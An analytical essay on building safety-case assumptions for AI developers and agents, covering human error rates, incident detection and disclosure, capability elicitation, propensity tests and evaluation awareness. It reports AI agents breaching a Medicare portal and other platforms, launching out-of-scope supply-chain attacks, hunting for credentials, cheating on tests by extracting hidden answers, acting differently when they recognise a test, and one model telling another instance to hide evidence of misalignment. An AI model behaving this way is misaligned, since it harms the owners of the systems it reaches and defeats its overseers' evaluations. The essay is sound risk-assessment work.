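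The argument is strongest for systems that outperform human experts and arrive within a few years. A coding agent that works on one company's software may need a much simpler safety case, and regulation that applied to every developer would make it easier for any one of them to stop. For the most capable systems, though, analysts shouldn't assume a safety-case developer just because a company has published a plan to become one.

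### Pressure and unwillingness

A company under pressure and an unwilling one may skip the same check, but they react differently when conditions change. Shlegeris separates them in a later Redwood Research essay, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In his model, a developer trades some of a system's usefulness for safety.

A rushed reasonable developer has the same beliefs and values as the person worried about safety, but outside constraints force it to move quickly. It adopts the safeguards that reduce risk most for the resources they require. An analyst can therefore expect it to have effective safeguards that require few resources, and to do more if new evidence makes the risk look worse.

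A developer with *limited political will* gives the risk a lower priority than the worried person does, but may still make concessions to its staff up to some total cost. If the staff choose the concessions, they will pick the most effective safeguards that fit within the limit, so the result can look much like that of a rushed reasonable developer with a smaller budget. Evidence of danger helps only if the disagreement is about facts. It may change nothing if the managers value the commercial benefit more highly.

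The model doesn't hold when a developer installs safeguards to satisfy someone else, such as a regulator or the public. Shlegeris points out that the developer then tries to win that group's approval, which may have little to do with how much a safeguard reduces risk. The company's 50 settings would then have different error rates. If an outside auditor checks 20 of them, those 20 may have an error rate of 1 in 1,000, while the other 30 have a rate of 1 in 50. The expected number of errors is then 20 × 0.001 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.62, nearly all of it from the settings that the auditor doesn't check.

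An analyst can look at what the company did the last time pressure eased to judge whether it skips checks because of pressure or unwillingness. If it skipped the second check before a launch but carried it out the week after, it was probably just short of time. If the engineers had a quiet month and the check still did not happen, lack of time was not the main reason.

Shlegeris has become less attached to the plan of relying on a few insiders and now puts more weight on getting companies to give up more for safety. He also expects AI companies to impose a takeover risk of roughly 10 or 20 per cent a year. Many people would dispute this estimate, which is far above the limits of his safety-case regime, but it explains why he thinks planners should spend more time on badly run developers.

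### Turning execution into an error rate

Human reliability analysis is the part of risk assessment that estimates how often people make mistakes. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a method called SPAR-H, which starts with a basic error rate and adjusts it for working conditions. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to apply the method.

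The analyst first decides whether a possible failure involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting complicated information to simply deciding to act. Action is the physical step that follows. The basic error rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action rate comes from simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

Next, the analyst rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating multiplies the error rate by a set amount. Barely adequate time, which is exactly as long as the task requires, multiplies it by 10, and high stress multiplies it by 2. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to leave a condition at its normal rating unless they have enough information about it and it affects performance.

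Suppose that the company's engineers enter the 50 settings with barely enough time to finish, while unexpected alarms from another system keep interrupting them. The error rate for each setting is then

*q* = 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02

or 1 in 50. The alarms are essential to this result. Stress often comes from a shortage of time, and Whaley and colleagues warn against counting the same influence twice. If the deadline were the only source of stress, the analyst should keep the multiplier of 10, drop the 2 and use 0.01.

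The calculation also leaves out diagnosis, which the guidance allows only when the analyst models the thinking as a separate failure. Leaving it out is reasonable if the engineers are copying values from a finished list, because whoever wrote the list did the thinking. If the engineers have to work out each value themselves, diagnosis adds an error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. The chance of an error of either kind is then 0.2 + 0.02 − (0.2 × 0.02), or about 0.22.

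| Conditions while entering the settings | Error rate per setting (*q*) | Expected errors in 50 settings | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a list, normal conditions | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Copying from a list, barely enough time | 0.01 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Copying from a list, barely enough time, stress from another cause | 0.02 | 1 | 64% |
| Working out each value, barely enough time, stress from another cause | 0.22 | 10.8 | Nearly 100% |

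The last column assumes that the errors are independent, so it equals 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. The last row is hard to believe for a working engineering team and probably stretches the method too far. SPAR-H deals with whole failures that usually involve several tasks, but the table applies it to each setting as a separate failure. The company would do better to treat writing the list as one separate task with its own chance of error.

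Only some of the settings would let the agent out if they were wrong. If there are 11 of these, each with a 0.02 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 0.20, the figure the company used in its estimate. Its cautious figure of 0.60 would require an error rate of about 0.08 per setting, four times as high. Whaley and colleagues describe the time ratings for diagnosis as best estimates with no deliberate margin, so an analyst who wants a conservative value has to add a margin separately and say so.

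Dependence between errors can change these results considerably. If the engineers misread one instruction, they may enter five related settings wrongly. Suppose the 50 settings form ten such groups of five, and each group has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is still 1, but the chance of at least one falls from 64 to 18 per cent, and errors occur five at a time. For a company that relies on several safeguards at once, a group of related errors may be worse than scattered single ones.

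A second engineer who checks the settings also helps less than the company might hope. If the checker independently misses 2 per cent of errors, the error rate falls from 0.02 to 0.0004. If the checker misses half of the errors because both engineers misunderstand the same instruction, it falls only to 0.01. Whaley and colleagues say that such dependence is likely when the two people know and trust each other and the checker does not use a written form. Adding a form is an easy improvement, but a mistake in the form can still mislead both engineers.

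The method also has a lower limit, which Whaley and colleagues suggest setting at 1 in 100,000 for a single failure. They note that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour, so an error rate of one in a million would have to include the chance that the operator dies at the controls. The careful company in the earlier example, with its error rate of 1 in 5,000, is well above the limit. To reach 1 in 5,000 from the basic rate of 1 in 1,000, its checks would have to catch 80 per cent of the remaining errors.

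### What the error rate leaves out

SPAR-H assigns numbers to failures that someone has already identified, but it provides no way to find others. To look for a 51st setting missing from the list, the company could ask engineers who did not write the list to draw up their own.

Slow changes in an organisation are also hard to capture. Engineers may skip a check once because of a deadline, see that nothing goes wrong, and then skip it regularly. The category for work processes is supposed to cover this, along with safety culture, communication, planning and management. Whaley and colleagues call it a "catch-all", and analysts can rate it only as poor, normal or good. A year-old rating may no longer describe the team running the test.

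Someone who turns the wrong dial in a control room changes one machine and may see the effect on a gauge, but a software engineer who puts a wrong value in a template can copy it into every test environment, and the software may still run normally. OpenAI's researchers reported an early case in 2019. While they were training a language model on human ratings, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people had rated worst. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 might well fit slips of this kind, but it does not measure how far an error spreads or how long it lasts.

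*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes another method that the NRC's staff have since developed. Even if a software company changed to this newer nuclear method, it would still have to check its past configurations to get data about its own work.

Suppose that two engineers separately recheck 500 settings from the company's last ten tests. One finds 6 errors and the other finds 5, with 3 in common. The second engineer therefore found half of the errors that the first one found. If the second engineer also found about half of the errors that the first one missed, the total is about 10. They found 8 different errors between them, so about 2 remain. Ten errors in 500 settings gives an error rate of 0.02, the same as the estimate from the nuclear method, but with much better support. If both engineers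 tend to overlook the same kinds of error, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

A smaller check can still rule out a high error rate. If the true rate were 2 per cent, a random sample of 150 settings would contain no errors only about 5 per cent of the time. Finding none would be good evidence that the rate is below 2 per cent, provided the engineers would have recognised an error and checked work done under similar pressure.

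### Detection and disclosure in the Medicare case

An error rate covers the mistakes people make when they set up a safeguard. The developer profile also needs to include assumptions about how quickly the company would notice an unauthorised action and whom it would tell.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the activity in a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other platforms in July. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reported that OpenAI spotted the activity in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

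The first assumption to fail was that OpenAI would notice promptly when an agent exceeded its permission. The company took at least six weeks to identify the access, and did so only because other incidents had led it to look. This is evidence against assuming that routine monitoring will catch such actions within days. The affected organisation did not catch the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

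Adding more people to watch the logs may not solve the problem. Whaley and colleagues note in their guidance for nuclear analysts that people are bad at long monitoring tasks, and their performance typically drops after about 30 minutes. A company that relies on staff to stop its agent in time should test them during an ordinary shift as well as in a short drill, when everyone is alert.

Disclosure took between 10 and 40 more days, depending on when in August OpenAI found the access. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro, and it sent the notice to a public mailbox for reporting security problems. The government could have started checking its own records while OpenAI finished the investigation, though some checking before a notification is reasonable because a hasty report can be wrong. A company can also arrange a direct contact in advance.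 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra, so the government may also have been responsible for some of the delays.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age reported that the information was aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor, and the agent's contact with three other Australian websites turned out to be normal. An incident that caused obvious damage might have come to light sooner. The case is therefore safer to use as evidence about quiet incidents, which are also the most likely to be missing from a clean log.

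The case is less clear evidence about candour. OpenAI looked for past incidents, found this one and reported it, which a less open company might not have done, but it reported slowly and through a poor channel. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament and described new internal measures. An analyst can count those measures once there is evidence that they work. Until then, the record supports assuming that disclosure takes weeks, unless the company has a disclosure deadline that it has already met.

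### Promises as evidence of willingness

Published commitments are the most accessible evidence of a developer's willingness, but they are weak evidence until keeping them becomes expensive. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay recalled that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had obtained to date, spread over four years, and said that it had then taken the promise back. The commenter thought that Shlegeris's 3 per cent would probably be even more computing power, and doubted that a rushed and unreasonable company would provide it.

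In the running example, the equivalent would be a written promise to repeat the test if anyone finds a wrong setting. An analyst should ask whether the company has ever repeated a test when doing so delayed a product. If this situation has never come up, the promise deserves some weight, particularly if a named person has the authority to enforce it. A company that has broken such a promise once needs to show what has changed.

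The wording of a company's statements also matters. A company may say it intends to keep risk at an acceptable level but not specify that level or what it will do if it can't reach it. It could then continue under almost any circumstances without breaking its word, so the statement gives the analyst no reason to assume the company would stop.

### Which errors become public

Most of what outsiders know about developers' mistakes comes from developers that looked for them and published what they found. OpenAI's researchers described the reversed reward, and Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained on its models' chains of thought. Counting these reports can make a more open company look more careless.

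Suppose one company makes 20 serious configuration errors in a year, finds 16 and publishes all 16. Another makes 60, finds 15 and publishes 5. The first company made a third as many errors as the second but published about three times as many. A published count depends on how many errors a company makes, what share of them it finds and what share of those it reports, and outsiders usually see only the count.

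Reported delays have a similar bias. The Medicare access took weeks to discover, but any average leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered. The typical delay for all incidents must therefore be longer than for known ones, perhaps much longer.

Publicity can also make configuration errors look more common than they are. Newspapers report on agents that break into government websites, but not on the thousands of test runs in which the settings were right. An analyst therefore can't calculate an error rate from news reports, because they omit the total number of runs. The 2026 breaches from test environments show that serious configuration errors happen at leading companies, but not how often.

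Checks that the company cannot easily select give better evidence. Engineers can plant known errors in a copy of the configuration and count how many the normal review finds. They can also recheck randomly chosen settings from past tests, including tests that seemed to go well. If the company does neither, its lack of known errors is weak evidence of competence, so an analyst should stay close to the estimate from the general method.

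### Choosing a profile for the company

The company in the running example has a deadline, engineers who want the settings to be right, and managers who have delayed a release once before. That fits a rushed reasonable developer. Its recheck of past settings supports an error rate of 0.02, with 0.08 as a cautious value because the recheck was small and the next deadline may be tighter. It should assume that detection takes weeks unless its drills on ordinary shifts show that it is faster.

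How much effort the company should spend defending this profile depends on whether another one would change the decision. With the cautious pre-drill values for the other three probabilities, an error rate of 0.02 gives a risk of about 1.6 per cent, which is over the company's limit of 1 per cent. The basic rate of 0.001 gives about 0.09 per cent, so the decision depends on whether the company assumes it is rushed or unhurried. To justify assuming it is unhurried, it would have to give the engineers more time, deal with the alarms and check a new sample of settings.

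Given the drill results, the company stays under its limit even if the error rate is 0.08. A reviewer who thinks the company is more careless than it believes itself to be can therefore still approve internal use, provided the drills resembled ordinary work and the team that took part is still on duty.

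## Setting the assumptions about the AI system

The second probability in the company's estimate is the chance that the agent finds and uses an error in the settings. For a given error, this is the find rate, *s*, which the company has so far set at 0.10 without evidence. The rate combines what the agent could do with what it is likely to do. An agent may be able to find a wrong setting but never look for one, or come across one by accident and leave it alone. Capability tests show whether the agent could find the error, but whether it would use the error depends on its propensity, what it knows about its situation and how consistently it behaves.

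Planners may assume a more adversarial system than they expect, so that their safeguards still work if the expectation is wrong. They should also record what they expect, because a reader who sees only the pessimistic assumption may mistake it for a forecast.

### Elicitation and the margin for what testing missed

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test. Testers improve the instructions, provide better tools, allow more time and remove safeguards that would make the model refuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, which tasks it can solve and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

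An AISI test published in December 2026 shows how much a cap can matter. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours.

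GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester with a five-hour limit would have recorded 12 failures in 12 attempts, and the usual statistics would have put the success rate below about 22 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound would have been correct for five-hour runs but would have badly underestimated what the model could do with more time.

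An elicitation margin is the amount an analyst adds to a measured capability to allow for what the test missed. Part of the margin covers chance. Suppose the company plants 20 errors in copies of its test environment, one at a time, and tells the agent to look for them. If the agent finds 10, the best estimate of the rate at which it finds errors is 0.5, but a true rate of up to about 0.7 could plausibly have produced the same result.

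The rest of the margin covers better elicitation. There is no formula for its size, but the company can check whether its own results have levelled off. If the agent finds 6 of the 20 errors in one hour, 9 in four hours and 10 in sixteen, more time probably won't add much. If the count is still rising quickly at sixteen hours, the result reflects the time limit more than the agent's ability. The company can also repeat the test on the same model with newer tools. If the model found 8 errors with last year's tools and finds 10 with this year's, the better tools raised the count by a quarter, and the company might allow for another increase of a quarter.

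Expert judgement is a poor substitute for these checks. Engadget reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI later described the result as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more.

Some conditions also made the task easier. Help Net Security lists several, including the lack of a security team to respond to the attack. An incorrect setting in the range also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is good evidence of what these models can do from inside a network, but it doesn't measure how often they would find such an error themselves.

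### How a scoring rule becomes an assumption

The same runs can give very different results depending on how evaluators score them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

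METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
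|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have completed the task honestly |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are representative |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable | Similar shortcuts would be available, and would count, in real use |

None of these assumptions is safe. A model that cheats may also have been able to do the work properly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the remaining tasks were not representative. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models based on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so this judgement depends partly on the developer's candour.

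The best way to score cheating depends on the decision. A manager who wants to know how much legitimate work the agent can do should count cheating as failure. When the goal is to measure adversarial capability, that rule discards some of the most useful evidence, because a model that exploits a bug in its test environment has found an error and used it. The company would learn more about *s* from the number of such cases than from any of the three time horizons.

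The problem extends beyond one model and one evaluator. The Decoder reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of AISI cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. Sol's rate was 12.6 per cent. These figures are close to the company's 0.10, but they are shares of all runs, including some that may have had no error to find, so they can't replace a test with planted errors.

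### What propensity tests measure

In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues offer an agent a permitted tool and a forbidden one in 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or preserving itself). They pair each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of time or money, which makes 5,874 tasks. In each task, the pressure increases over twelve messages from senders with more and more authority. The task ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

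Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the forbidden tool most often under pressure, in 79.0 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's o3 chose it least often. The models' statements about the safety rules were also a poor guide to whether they followed them. The company therefore can't set its assumption about propensity by asking the agent what it would do.

The design may make the 79 per cent figure look more alarming than it is. Because the permitted tool always fails, an agent can finish the task only by breaking the rule, and it faces that choice repeatedly. An agent with a 12 per cent chance of breaking the rule at each of twelve levels of pressure would break it in about 79 per cent of runs. In the company's ordinary work, most permitted tools function. On the other hand, the benchmark clearly warns its agents about the forbidden tool, and an engineer who doesn't know that a setting is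 wrong can't warn anyone about it.

AISI tested propensity differently in September 2026, using a simulation that drew on earlier incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra attacked software that was outside the scope of its task and that other people's systems rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Astra completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

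The test conditions limit what we can conclude from these figures. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, so the test measured what the model tends to do without one of its usual safeguards. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made it more likely to take an unauthorised route.

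Permission was also ambiguous. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the scope explicit, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the attacks. AISI also found unsanctioned actions outside simulations, against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of another test.

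OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one set of 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, which would matter if the company had left a password where the model could find it.

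The two rankings can both be right, because propensity depends on the situation. Suppose some of the company's tasks resemble AISI's simulation and the rest resemble OpenAI's simulated work. If a serious flag and a completed attack count equally, which is a rough comparison, Astra is safer when fewer than about 1 in 320 tasks resemble AISI's simulation, and Sol is safer above that proportion. The company therefore needs to know how often its engineers leave an agent stuck on a task that has an unauthorised workaround, and its own logs are the best source for this.

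### Whether the system knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can increase during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run.

An example shows how such a rise could affect what the company can infer from its clean log. Suppose the test has 300 tasks, and an unsafe agent would take an unauthorised action in 1 per cent of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, but always behaves well in those it does. Before the test, the company again puts the chance that the agent is unsafe at 10 per cent.

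| Tasks in which the agent recognises a test | Tasks that still provide evidence | Chance that an unsafe agent leaves a clean log | Chance that the agent is unsafe, given a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 294 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20.6% | 238 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 120 | 30% | 3.2% |
| 93% | 21 | 81% | 8% |

The rise to 20.6 per cent moves the company from well within its 1 per cent limit to the edge of it, although the log has not changed. The true effect could be larger. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, and the tasks that would reveal the most about an unsafe agent may be the easiest to recognise, because they contain an obvious temptation.

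Removing the clues is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI and one of its own human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A coding agent in the company's test environment might notice that nobody has edited a file for months, or that every task arrives exactly a minute after the last.

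Transformer, a publication about AI, described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that the model may behave well in order to pass. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and said readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

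Awareness can also distort a bad result. AISI considered it the main limitation of its simulation, since a model that notices its surroundings are simulated may act differently and might take an action it would avoid if real people could be hurt. According to Punto Informatico, Astra sometimes justified its attacks by claiming that they were not dangerous or not forbidden. The 29.2 per cent could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do in real use.

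METR was reassured that Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported other misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer such problems, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An analyst who sees a fall in serious flags, like the one from Sol to Astra, therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the behaviour itself has improved.

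The company can get partial evidence by giving the agent real tasks from its records, with the original files and the usual untidiness, and comparing its behaviour with that in the purpose-built test. When counting clean results, the company should leave out any run in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test. It can't identify runs in which the agent recognised a test without mentioning it, so it should choose a lower row in the table than the one matching its count.

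### Coherent and incoherent failure

Many discussions of misalignment picture a coherent strategist, a system with a stable aim of its own that behaves well in tests and waits for a real opportunity. Other failures are erratic and serve no aim at all. To find out how the balance changes, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions and tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

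error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

Two coding agents might each produce work that has to pass ten checks. The first always fails the same two checks and passes the other eight. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 20 per cent chance of failing each check on any attempt. Its error for each check is 0.20, made up of 0.04 from bias (0.2²) and 0.16 from variance (0.2 × 0.8), which gives an error-incoherence of 0.8. Both agents fail a fifth of the checks on average, but an engineer can predict exactly which checks the first one will fail.

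In every setting that Hägele and colleagues tested, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so harder tasks needing more reasoning doesn't fully explain the result. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

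The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. The models date from 2025, and most of the tasks had a known correct answer, which the measure requires. An agent with a hidden aim might answer all such questions correctly. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched the intended ones fairly well for their tasks. They worry that where the two differ, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Error-incoherence is a share of the total error, so a high value doesn't mean that the consistent part is small enough to ignore.

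In the AISI results, Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, which looks inconsistent from one run to the next, but within a successful run it followed a plan through many steps. In Zero Energy, which was newer and much longer, both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and kept working towards the assigned goal for many hours. The models can clearly sustain effort, but it is uncertain how often they would direct it at a goal that nobody assigned.

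Which of these pictures the company assumes affects how much evidence its test provides. If failures are erratic, each of the 300 tasks is a separate chance to see one, so a longer test provides more evidence. If a single stable aim leads the agent to behave well whenever it suspects a test, the results are not independent, and the last 200 tasks add very little to the first 100. Averaging several attempts reduces erratic errors in a test, as Hägele and colleagues found, but it helps much less with an agent that has access to live code, because some actions can't be undone.

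Copies of an agent raise the same question of independence. Suppose ten sessions can each search a tenth of the environment. If each picks its tenth at random, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one finds a given error. If they share notes and divide the search, one of them will find it. METR mentions that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included a model's attempts to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. These attempts don't show that copies usually cooperate, but they are a good reason not to assume that copies never do. The company should either allow shared notes in its planted-error trials or block them in actual use.

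### A low and a high find rate

The company can now replace its illustrative 0.10 with an estimate from trials. Each trial contains one planted error and as much work as the company expects the agent to do before someone next rechecks the settings. When told to look, the agent found 10 of the 20 errors, or 0.5. In another 20 trials, the company gives the agent ordinary tasks with a tight deadline and arranges for it to come across an error that would help. The agent uses the error in 4 of them, or 0.2. The low find rate is then

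*s* = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

This is a best estimate, and its two parts probably err in opposite directions. An agent told to search will find more errors than one busy with other work, so 0.5 may be too high. If the agent suspects that the trials are tests, 0.2 may be too low. Allowing for chance in both samples gives upper values of about 0.7 and 0.4, whose product, 0.28, is close to the cautious figure of 0.30 that the company used earlier.

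The high find rate is *s* = 1, which means that the agent finds and uses every error that exists. This value needs no supporting trial because it is the largest possible. It describes the coherent strategist with enough time and knowledge of all 50 settings. With it, the estimate no longer depends on arguments about elicitation, evaluation awareness or coherence, and only the company's own error rate remains to be checked. The drawback is that the agent's good behaviour in the trials no longer affects the estimate.

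Until recently, *s* = 1 would have seemed extreme for an agent searching a well-protected network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere above about 78 per cent under the conditions of that test. A value near 1 now reasonably describes what some models could do with a clear goal and nobody to stop them, but it still does not predict what they would do unprompted.

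### What a new model changes

Suppose the company replaces its agent's underlying model, which is like GPT-5.6 Sol, with one like GPT-6 Astra. The 50 settings and the engineers stay the same, but the old trials no longer apply to the agent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates on long cybersecurity scenarios of 27 per cent for Sol and 59 per cent for Astra. If the agent's chance of finding a planted error rose in the same proportion, it would go from 0.5 to 1.09, so the company should assume the maximum of 1.

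The two available comparisons would change the propensity value of 0.2 in opposite directions. Serious flags in OpenAI's simulated tasks fell by about half, which would lower the value to 0.09. The rate of completed attacks in AISI's simulation rose more than fourfold, which would raise the value to 0.93.

| | Could find the error | Would use it | Find rate (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, from the company's trials | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
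| New model, scaled by OpenAI's flags | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| New model, scaled by AISI's simulation | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Upper limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These estimates are rough because they adjust the company's figures using ratios from other people's tests. But the two estimates for the new model differ by a factor of ten, entirely because of propensity. The old model's limited ability gave the company some protection, which would have held even if the agent's inclinations were worse than they seemed. With the new model, a low find rate depends entirely on the agent's inclination not to use what it finds.

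The change could reverse the company's decision. After the drills, its cautious estimate of the risk was about 0.8 per cent, using a find rate of 0.30. With *s* = 1 and everything else the same, the estimate rises to 2.7 per cent, above the limit of 1 per cent.

Some new models require less work. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it carried over a previous judgement of low risk because the model was an incremental improvement, with no changes to its architecture, training incentives or access that would greatly affect the risk. The company could apply the same conditions and briefly repeat the planted-error trials. A move from Sol to Astra would fail these conditions on capability alone, since OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its own risk framework.

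After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reported. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the agency's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

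Before the new model works on live code, the company can repeat both sets of trials with it while keeping the current agent in service. Until the results are in, it can use *s* = 1 for the new model.

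## Checking whether one side is judged more harshly than the other

Until the company has tested its new model, it assumes that the agent will find and use every wrong setting, but even its cautious error rate for its engineers is only 0.08. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether the company is being harder on the agent than on itself. Unequal assumptions can be justified, but the company should be able to give a reason for each difference.

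People who disagree about the risks of AI often accuse each other of this kind of imbalance. Some think that stories of AI catastrophe portray people as absurdly careless, while others think the same stories portray them as too competent. Critics also complain that developers, in their safety arguments, examine the AI system closely but take their own work for granted.

### Gifted designers who don't test

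In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to scenarios in which a machine follows an instruction too literally. In one, an AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a system told to make paper clips turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips.

Pinker calls these scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI system but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the system is clever enough to work out how to rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people want.

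His evidence about people is that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. But that record mostly shows what engineers can do once they have learned from accidents what to fix. A company with a new kind of system has few accidents to learn from, so the record is weaker evidence about the first years of a technology.

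In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. On this view, Pinker can't cite a safety culture as a reason to stop discussing how AI systems might fail.

Pinker and Russell argued about testing in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast debate. Russell pointed out that Intel checked its Pentium chip with billions of test calculations and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuits. Trying to prove mathematically that the circuits met their specification would have exposed it. For a powerful AI system, such a proof would have to cover everything the system might do to the world, which is much harder.

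Russell also gave an example of clever people choosing the wrong goal. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, or how often users click on what a site shows them. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped optimising for it years earlier because it was the incorrect objective.

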